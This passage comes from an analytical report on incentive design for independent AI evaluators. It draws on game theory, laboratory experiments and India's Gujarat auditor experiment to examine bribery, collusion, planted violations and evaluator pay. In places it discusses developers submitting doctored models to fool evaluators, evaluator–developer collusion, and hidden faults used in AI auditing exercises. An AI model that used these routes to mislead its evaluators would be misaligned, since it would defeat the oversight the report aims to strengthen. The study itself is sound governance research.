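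Noise does more harm when audit results are private. Suppose only the evaluator sees the result and only the developer is tempted to cheat. Under Levin's contract, the developer loses money after a bad report, and the relationship sometimes ends. At δ = 0.9, this contract works up to an error rate of about 43%. But at 40%, even an honest relationship lasts only nine rounds on average, and each party's payoff falls to 0.5 per round.

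Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies penalties that software enforces in networks where independent suppliers provide services such as data storage or wireless coverage. Each supplier posts collateral, and if it fails an audit it loses part of that collateral and some of its future income. To deter a breach, these losses together must be at least as large as the "deterrence ratio", the gain from a breach divided by how much the breach raises the chance of failing. In the running example the ratio is 0.5/0.8, which is again 0.625.

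Qazi calculates this ratio for the breach that is hardest to deter, assuming the supplier manipulates the evidence as well as it can. If a profitable breach does not change the supplier's chance of failing the audit, no amount of collateral deters it. His condition also requires a public audit result and a penalty rule that nobody can change afterwards, and a developer and an evaluator with private results have neither.

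### More frequent audits and shorter relationships

Five independent checks on the same decision, each wrong 40% of the time, have a combined χ² of 1.16, compared with 0.17 for one check. Reporting only the majority verdict reduces the combined χ² to about 0.62, because it hides the margin, and a vote of five to none is much stronger evidence than a vote of three to two. An evaluator therefore does better to act on the full count.

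Auditing more often helps only if it produces more information in total. Suppose results are wrong 30% of the time and the evaluator splits each round into two, doing half the work in each. The discount factor per round rises to about 0.95, but χ² per round falls to about 0.33, and the minimum standard deviation of payoffs rises only from 0.19 to 0.20. If the evaluator instead does the full amount of work in each shorter round, the minimum falls to 0.13. Sugaya and Wolitzky say patience should be measured relative to the rate at which information arrives rather than to calendar time.

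For different discount factors, the next table gives the highest error rate at which the two-state scheme works and the largest share of rounds in which the bound allows both parties to be honest.

| Discount factor δ | Highest ε for the two-state scheme | Both honest, ε = 10% | Both honest, ε = 30% | Both honest, ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 16.7% | At most 97.3% | At most 79.2% | At most 45.5% |
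| **0.9** | 31.5% | At most 99.7% | At most 97.2% | At most 88.2% |
| **0.99** | 33.2% | At most 99.97% | At most 99.7% | At most 98.8% |

Greater patience hardly helps the two-state scheme once δ is 0.9, because the scheme is already close to its limit of one third. It raises what other strategies might achieve by much more. The expected length of the relationship matters most when it is short. If OpenAI and Transluce thought their planned second assessment had only an even chance of happening, with the same odds for any assessment after it, each would have a δ of at most 0.5. No strategies could then keep both parties honest in even half of their rounds if audit results were wrong 40% of the time. A firm commitment to the next assessment would help them more than a modest improvement in the tests.

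### One evaluator and many developers

An evaluator that watches several developers has to divide its attention. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) extends the same economists' earlier bound to groups whose members each face independent noise. It measures information by channel capacity, the most that a result can be expected to reduce uncertainty about what happened. Cooperation is impossible if the capacity per member is much smaller than 1 − δ. If total capacity is fixed, doubling the size of the group therefore requires 1 − δ to be about half as large.

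The evaluator can do little better than inspect members at random, but how it punishes them matters a great deal. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare penalties for individuals with a threat to punish everyone if the number of bad results crosses a threshold. In a large group, one member's conduct almost never decides whether that happens. A threshold extreme enough to make each member's conduct matter would almost never be crossed, so the punishment would have to be enormous. Collective threats therefore work only if 1/(1 − δ) grows exponentially with the size of the group.

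The contrast fits a cartel they describe, a federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. The federation monitors each member's sales and can search and fine those who break its rules, rather than relying on the threat of a price war. Pausing the whole AI industry after too many failed audits would be a collective threat, the weaker kind. But AI has only a handful of leading developers, so exponential growth is less of an obstacle there than in Quebec.

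### When more private information makes things worse

In the bound, better information always loosens the limit, but Zhu (2019) argues in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* that giving a private evaluator more information can leave both sides worse off. In his model, an employer privately judges a worker and may dismiss the worker after a bad report.

Zhu distinguishes the incentive power of information from its statistical power. In a simple case where each result is either good or bad, incentive power is d − α, the amount by which a breach raises the chance of a bad result. This determines how large a punishment has to be. Statistical power is 1 − α, the chance that an honest party avoids a bad result. Weak evidence can add to incentive power while greatly reducing statistical power.

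The earlier example with graded results shows how this could happen in an audit. The developer receives a penalty of 1.02 only after a severe result, and an honest developer loses about 0.01 per round. If the evaluator also imposes this penalty after mildly bad results, cutting corners raises the chance of a penalty by 80 percentage points instead of 49, so the developer has an even stronger reason to be honest. But an honest developer then loses 0.10 per round, ten times as much as before.

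Both parties would prefer the evaluator to ignore mild results, but it cannot credibly promise to do so because nobody else sees the results. In Zhu's model, an employer that gains nothing from any particular report uses its discretion to get as much effort as possible from the worker, so it reports a failure whenever the evidence points toward one. The worker foresees this and accepts only a contract with weaker punishments. In Zhu's most extreme example, the worker makes an effort when the employer learns only of occasional mishaps. When the employer also receives a continuous stream of weak evidence, the worker makes no effort under the best remaining contract.

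The remedy in his model is to sample less often, for instance by measuring total output at intervals instead of following it continuously. This loses information, but what remains has a better balance of the two powers. Collecting the continuous record and reading it later makes matters worse. Delay therefore has the opposite effect from the one Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found for shared results.

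In Macleod's, Levin's and Fuchs's models of private evaluation, better information never hurts. They differ from Zhu on what an indifferent evaluator does. Their equilibria let it follow a plan that ignores weak evidence, but Zhu considers such self-restraint implausible. An AI evaluator could at least publish in advance what it will count as a bad result, although outsiders could not easily check that it had followed those criteria. Zhu's finding is therefore a better argument for fixed criteria than for restricting an embedded assessor's access. Zhu's analysis also leaves out a benefit of weak evidence, which is that it can lead an assessor to a hazard in the AI model.

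### What people do in the laboratory

The three experiments below show how people handle the kind of noise that causes problems in the theory. In each, pairs of subjects played a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which takes the place of δ.

Aoyagi and colleagues' comparison of exact, shared and private results came closest to the running example. They tested 206 subjects in New York, with δ set to 0.9 and g and l both about 0.36, and the noisy results were wrong 10% of the time.

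*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports an experiment with a δ of 0.875 and varying error rates. An error switched a subject's move to the opposite one. Both partners saw the resulting move, but only the subject whose move was switched knew it was a mistake. The figures below come from the experiment's most favourable payoffs, where g and l were one third.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested a harder version of the problem in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*. They set δ, g and l to 0.8, and the shared results were wrong 20% of the time. The errors were independent for one group, while for the other the two results always matched if both partners had made the same choice. Subjects could chat for two minutes before each game.

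| Experiment | Results | Error rate | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aoyagi and colleagues** | Exact | 0% | 46% |
| | Shared | 10% | 58% |
| | Private | 10% | 46% |
| **Fudenberg and colleagues** | Exact | 0% | 78% |
| | Shared | 6.25% | 82% |
| | Shared | 12.5% | 59% |
| **Bao and colleagues** | Shared, independent errors | 20% | 79% |
| | Shared, correlated errors | 20% | 78% |

Payoffs and procedures differed between experiments, so cooperation levels are comparable only within each one. Aoyagi and colleagues found significantly more cooperation with shared noisy results than with exact ones, but cooperation with private results did not differ statistically significantly from either. First-round cooperation with private results was 61%, which is 26 to 35 percentage points above what earlier experiments predict for a single round with these payoffs, so simple goodwill is unlikely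 to explain it.

Cooperation survived largely because subjects were slow to punish defections. In Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games where the payoffs could support cooperation, subjects still cooperated 63–77% of the time just after their partner's first defection, versus 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating. Aoyagi and colleagues likewise found that strategies were more lenient when results were noisy, which reduced the effect of noise on subjects' earnings. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that subjects with private results were less willing to return to cooperation after punishing than those with shared results.

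Leniency has limits. When Fudenberg and colleagues doubled the error rate from 6.25% to 12.5%, cooperation fell from 82% to 59%. With less favourable payoffs, under which permanent defection was the only equilibrium, it fell to 32%. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records one attempt to replicate the experiment, which succeeded.

The experiment by Bao and colleagues tests whether people use a very reliable signal when they have one. In the correlated group, the two results could differ only if the partners had made different choices, so a subject who had cooperated and saw a mismatch could be certain that the partner had breached. When only one partner breached, the results differed 68% of the time. More than half the subjects in this group adopted strategies based on mismatches, and most of those subjects never cooperated again after seeing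 one. When a subject had cooperated and only the partner's result was bad, the subject cooperated in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 79% in the independent group, where the same pair of results did not prove a breach. Better evidence led to more punishment, but the overall level of cooperation stayed the same.

Bao and colleagues found this surprising because they thought the independent group had no cooperative equilibrium. But they considered only permanent withdrawal, which requires a δ of about 0.81. The two-state scheme works with their payoffs and error rate whenever δ is at least 0.74, so theory allows some cooperation in both groups. The subjects do not seem to have used that scheme either, since always cooperating best fits the behaviour of about three quarters of the independent group. The chat beforehand may have helped, as Bao and colleagues suggest.

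There is less research on much higher error rates. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama with private results that were right either 90% or 60% of the time. Subjects cooperated less when results were less accurate, but still cooperated more often after a good result than after a bad one. With the payoffs in the 60% condition, the two-state scheme cannot work at error rates above 39.6%, so it narrowly fails at that condition's 40% error rate, however patient the subjects are.

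In all these experiments, the partners stayed together for the whole game. Aoyagi and colleagues also review studies in which subjects met a randomly chosen member of a group in each round and could not see how that person had treated others. Cooperation was fragile and lasted only in very small groups, even when it was theoretically possible in larger ones. A developer that used a different evaluator for each launch would be in a similar position if the evaluators never shared information about the developer.

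## Third parties that pay, assign or test the evaluator

When only one party sees a result, the developer and the evaluator can punish a breach only by destroying something of value, because any fine one pays goes to the other. A third party can collect the fine instead, so its value isn't lost. It can also choose, pay and check the evaluator. Similar changes made pollution auditors in India far more honest, though bribery and secret tip-offs can defeat some of them.

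### A fund that pays the fines back

Suppose an industry body sets up a fund. The developer pays the fund 0.625 whenever the evaluator reports a bad result, and the fund pays the developer 0.0625 in every round, whatever the result. An honest developer gets a bad result one time in ten, so it breaks even on average. A developer that cuts corners pays 0.5625 on average and receives 0.0625, so it loses 0.5 on average, which cancels what it gained by cutting corners.

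The evaluator earns the same whatever it reports, so it loses nothing by reporting truthfully. If the developer's reports about the evaluator trigger the same fine and rebate, both parties earn the full 1 per round, instead of 0.9375 under money burning. The parties do not need to be patient, or even to meet again.

A developer's rebate must not depend on the reports about that developer. If the fund returned each developer's fines at the end of the year, the fines would deter nobody. If it divided all fines equally among five developers, each would get back a fifth of what it had paid, and the fine would have to rise to about 0.78. The evaluator must get no share of the fines. A rival developer that acted as evaluator and received a share would profit from every bad report it wrote, so it is best not to have developers evaluate each other.

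The fund also takes on some risk. Over 100 rounds with one honest developer, it expects to collect 6.25 in fines but could easily collect 2 more or 2 less. A wrong estimate of the error rate is a more serious risk. If results are wrong 20% of the time, the fund must charge a fine of 0.83 to keep the developer honest, so a fine of 0.625 would be too low.

### Buying a good report

The fund gives the developer a reason to bribe the evaluator. After a bad result, the developer loses 0.625 if the evaluator reports it, and the evaluator gains nothing by reporting it. Any bribe below 0.625 makes both better off. If they split the saving equally, the developer pays a bribe of about 0.31 instead of the fine. Cutting corners makes a bad result 80 percentage points more likely, so it now costs the developer only 0.25 in expected bribes and gains it 0.5. Because bad results go unreported, the fund pays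 rebates and collects no fines.

The same kind of bargain undermines money burning. A fine of 1.25 would restore the deterrent if the parties always split the saving equally, because the bribe would then be 0.625. But no fine is large enough if the evaluator can extort money by threatening to report a bad result after seeing a good one, because the developer then pays regardless of how it behaves.

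An honest developer and evaluator have less reason to agree in advance that every report will be good. Such an agreement would save the developer 0.0625 per round in fines, but it would also remove the threat of fines that keeps the developer honest. In the running example, both gain more from honest testing than they would without penalties. The danger is greater before a big launch, when the developer may gain more by cutting corners than the evaluator loses. If so, the two can agree on a false report in advance.

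The fund could outbid the developer by paying the evaluator 0.625 for each bad report, which would leave nothing to gain from a bribe. But the evaluator would then report a bad result every time. A fund that knows only what the evaluator reports cannot adjust this payment to remove both the temptation to take a bribe and the temptation to report bad results falsely.

Threats can sway an evaluator, just as bribes can. The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel study anti-corruption schemes in which an authority relies on messages from an informed monitor, and the person being monitored can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor. A developer that decides which evaluators get access next year can make such a threat without stating it.

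### Paying for catches or for missing nothing

An evaluator that earns the same whatever it reports may not bother to search, even if nobody bribes it. Rahman (2010) points out in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* that the contracts in the standard models of private evaluation therefore fail if searching takes any effort or money.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, argue that paying regulators a bounty for every proven breach would fail. They model regulatory markets, in which a government licenses private regulators and requires each AI company to hire one. A regulator can invest in good detection methods or do almost nothing. Companies see which it has chosen and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Good detection makes a difference only if it leads companies to choose safety, but then the regulator finds no breaches and earns no bounty.

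In the running example, suppose that a diligent search costs the evaluator 0.5 more than a shallow one and that a proven breach earns a bounty of 1. A diligent evaluator would make 0.4 per round against a developer that always cheats. But if the developer sees that the evaluator is diligent and becomes honest, the evaluator earns no bounties and loses 0.5, so it does better to search shallowly and earn nothing.

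Bova and his co-authors recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay the regulator every time unless it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have detected. If an evaluator gets 1 per round on these terms, a diligent evaluator with an honest developer keeps 0.5 after its costs, while a lazy evaluator with a cheating developer keeps the full 1 unless an outsider discovers the breach. Diligence is therefore more profitable if the outsider discovers more than half of the breaches that a lazy evaluator misses. With a payment of 2, that threshold falls to a quarter.

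In simulations where regulators and companies copy successful strategies, Bova and colleagues find that vigilant incentives can sustain good regulation and that bounties destabilise it. They also warn against paying regulators too much, since stronger regulation slows companies down even where the risks are low. The government must be able to tell when a regulator has missed something, so it cannot delegate all oversight.

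Their result depends on companies seeing how hard the regulator works, which a developer usually cannot do in advance. If the developer is honest anyway, a lazy evaluator misses nothing and keeps its full payment, so vigilant incentives give the evaluator no reason to search. The same problem arises in the inspection game, where checking is wasted effort if there is never anything to find.

The outsider could keep changing the payments as the parties adapt. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* takes this approach with two AI agents, one that writes code and one that checks it, while a third program adjusts the rewards of both. In tests on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by as much as 52%. With fixed rewards, the two agents' behavior would not settle. But the agents learn gradually, so the third program can keep adjusting the rewards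 to hold them near a target outcome, in which the first agent's work is sound and the second does not waste effort checking it. Companies can anticipate the next change, so the result is weak evidence about how they would behave.

### Planting violations

Rahman's solution is to make sure the monitor sometimes has something to find. In his opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he has counted it, so Ann sometimes secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. If Bob doesn't count the money, he doesn't know which report will earn his wage.

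An outsider can do the same with an evaluator. Suppose the outsider plants a violation in 10% of rounds, for instance by having the developer submit a doctored model. The evaluator gets about 0.69 for reporting a good result when nothing was planted, 6.25 for reporting a bad result when a violation was planted, and nothing otherwise. As before, the evaluator's results are wrong 10% of the time and a diligent search costs it an extra 0.5.

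| What the evaluator does | Average payment | Cost of searching | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports good without searching** | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| **Reports bad without searching** | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| **Searches and reports truthfully** | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Slightly larger payments make the diligent search strictly best. The outsider can recover the average cost by charging the evaluator a fixed fee in advance. As before, 0.625 is the temptation divided by d − α, so here too the payments must be larger when results are noisier.

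The less often the outsider plants violations, the larger the prize for finding one must be. If it plants them in only 1% of rounds, the prize has to be 62.5. If it can pay no more than 10, it must plant violations in at least 6.25% of rounds. Rahman shows that the parties can approach honest work with almost no planted violations only if payments can grow without bound.

The method is common outside AI. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. Some police forces have left wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand them in. The blind auditing exercises described earlier, in which one team hides a fault in an AI model and another looks for it, already use the necessary technique, but they do so to measure auditors' skill rather than to decide their pay.

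Planting need not cause much harm. In Rahman's main example, the worker has to stop working now and then, so the firm loses output. He suggests replacing this with something that doesn't reduce output and that the monitor could check just as well, such as the colour of the worker's socks. A doctored AI model doesn't harm the public if only the evaluator ever receives it.

Rahman proves that testing the monitor does not require an endless chain of testers. If the evaluator finds a shortcut that produces the same pattern of reports as a full search, whatever the developer does, nobody can detect it. But the shortcut still catches the developer's breaches, so nobody needs to prevent it. Shortcuts that change the pattern of reports are detectable, and the outsider can make them unprofitable.

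The plants must look like real violations. The payments in the example reward a bad report only if there was a plant, so the evaluator reports a genuine breach only because it might be a plant. After a bad result, the evaluator believes there is a 50% chance that there was a plant. Reporting the result is then worth about 3.1 on average, and hiding it about 0.35. But an evaluator that recognised the breach as genuine would earn 0.69 by hiding it and nothing by reporting it. To get that evaluator to report, the outsider would have to add a reward for real breaches that somebody later confirms.

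### Keeping the plants secret

If the outsider asks the developer to submit a doctored model, the developer can warn the evaluator. An evaluator that always knew which rounds contained a doctored model would not need to search, and without searching it would never find a real breach. It would collect 1.25 per round, twice its net income from honest work, so it would pay the developer up to 0.625 per round for the warnings.

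Rahman acknowledges that his contracts are vulnerable to collusion. In one version, the worker has no incentive to tell the monitor the truth for free, but the monitor can still buy the information. He argues that adding a second worker makes collusion-resistant contracts possible.

An outsider with its own copy of the model could plant the fault without telling the developer. This would also make ordinary bribery harder. If the evaluator gets a bad result but reports a good one, it expects to lose about 2.8, because the fault may have been planted. The developer would not pay a bribe that large to avoid a fine of less than 1. The protection fails if the developer can prove to the evaluator that the outsider did not plant the fault. Developers that guard their models closely may also refuse to give a copy to another organisation.

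Rahman's argument requires someone other than the monitor or the worker to plant violations. A monitor that had to pay the worker from its own funds would never confirm that the worker had done the job. A worker who had to plant the violations would skip doing so to save the prize money. Similarly, a developer that checks its evaluator with a flaw it already knows about should not be the one that pays for finding it, because it could deny that the flaw was there.

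### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside payment and checking comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting industrial plants have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution regulator. The plants hire and pay the auditors themselves. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

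Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
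- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

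| | Readings above the legal limit in back-checks | Readings above the legal limit in audit reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Old rules** | 44% | 16% |
| **New rules** | 39% | 33% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the back-checks found. Under the new rules, they reported about 86% as many. Auditors under the old rules also tended to report readings just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An invented reading in that range shows compliance without looking suspiciously low. The new rules reduced the share of auditors' particle readings in that range to 39%, still above the 14% of back-checks.

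About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect also depends on a few plants with extreme readings, and it falls to about 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and her co-authors think those readings were genuine because the plants had a record of violations.

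### Which of the changes worked

The experiment tested all these changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test the parts separately, and that some parts would probably not work alone.

Their reasoning matches the theory. Higher pay without back-checks would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements. Assignment also makes bribes harder to arrange, and back-checks raise the bribe an auditor will demand.

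Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms joining the scheme, or simply from auditors having more money, since a richer firm could have done better work everywhere. Proper measurement raised an auditor's costs by an estimated 26,000 rupees per plant, but the new fee was only about 21,000 above the old price, so on average an auditor could have made more by taking the money and inventing the figures.

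The evidence on accuracy pay and back-checks is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, with no similar jump at other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but all the auditors under the new rules started receiving it at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of that year could be responsible. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old rules after one of their other clients had a back-check, perhaps because they realised that these plants could be back-checked too. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

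The experiment did not measure the separate effects of random assignment and central payment. Plants could also still cheat, because auditors under both sets of rules arranged their visits in advance. A plant could run its filters or turn down its boilers for the day, much as an AI developer could submit a doctored model. In either case, even honest auditors will report good results.

### How AI developers choose and pay their evaluators

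AI evaluation today looks more like auditing under Gujarat's old rules than under its new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while METR takes no payment for its evaluations. METR therefore has no fee to lose after a harsh report, but a developer can still decline to invite it back. Assigning evaluators at random would remove that risk, but paying them from a central fund would not if developers still chose them.

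Credit ratings give some reason to worry about evaluators being paid by the companies they assess. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, so it has more at stake than the assessment itself. That is a reason to check its work, but it does not show that anything is wrong with it.

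Evaluators have begun to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, the body behind the voluntary standard AEF-1 mentioned earlier, has minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), these cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Payment that depends on what an evaluator finds corrupts its reports, but rules against it need careful wording. A ban on all variable pay would also exclude payment that depends on whether findings survive a later check, which was part of what worked in Gujarat.

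Brundage and colleagues propose measures like those in the Gujarat scheme. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new role. Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of audit quality, and they want a government-backed body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

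Accreditation is the easiest of these to write into law, but in Gujarat it achieved little by itself. Under the old rules there, auditors needed certificates, renewed every two years, and the regulator could ban them for filing false reports. No audit team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still passed more than half of the violations as compliant. A law that requires AI companies to hire a registered auditor, but lets them choose and pay the auditor, would recreate that system unless somebody also checks the audits.

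The US reform of financial auditing went further in some ways. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and her co-authors wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

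Several conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce in AI. The state had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements, whereas AI has only a handful of leading developers and its evaluators specialise. A lottery could send Transluce to look for covert behaviour and Apollo to examine the quality of OpenAI's tests, which would waste each one's expertise. Having few evaluations would also make each evaluator's accuracy harder to judge. If AI companies commissioned 20 major evaluations a year, back-checks on 20% of them would produce only four comparisons across all the evaluators.

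A second evaluation would also be noisier than a second water sample. Two competent evaluators can disagree about a model because they chose different tasks or scored cheating differently, and paying them for agreement would push them toward the same standard tests. Planted faults avoid this problem because the outsider knows the right answer. They are probably the better basis for paying AI evaluators for accuracy, though nobody has tried them in a field experiment like the one in Gujarat.

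Assignment by an outsider also has a drawback that the Indian experiment could not show. The earlier sections rely on the evaluator being free to leave a developer it suspects of cheating. An evaluator assigned by lottery cannot threaten to leave, and if the two will not meet again, neither has a future relationship to protect. Honest testing then depends entirely on the fines, back-checks and prizes. In Gujarat, a strong regulator backed these measures, and about 10% of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once as a penalty in the year before the experiment. A truthful report on an AI developer will change the developer's conduct only if somebody is able and willing to act on the report.
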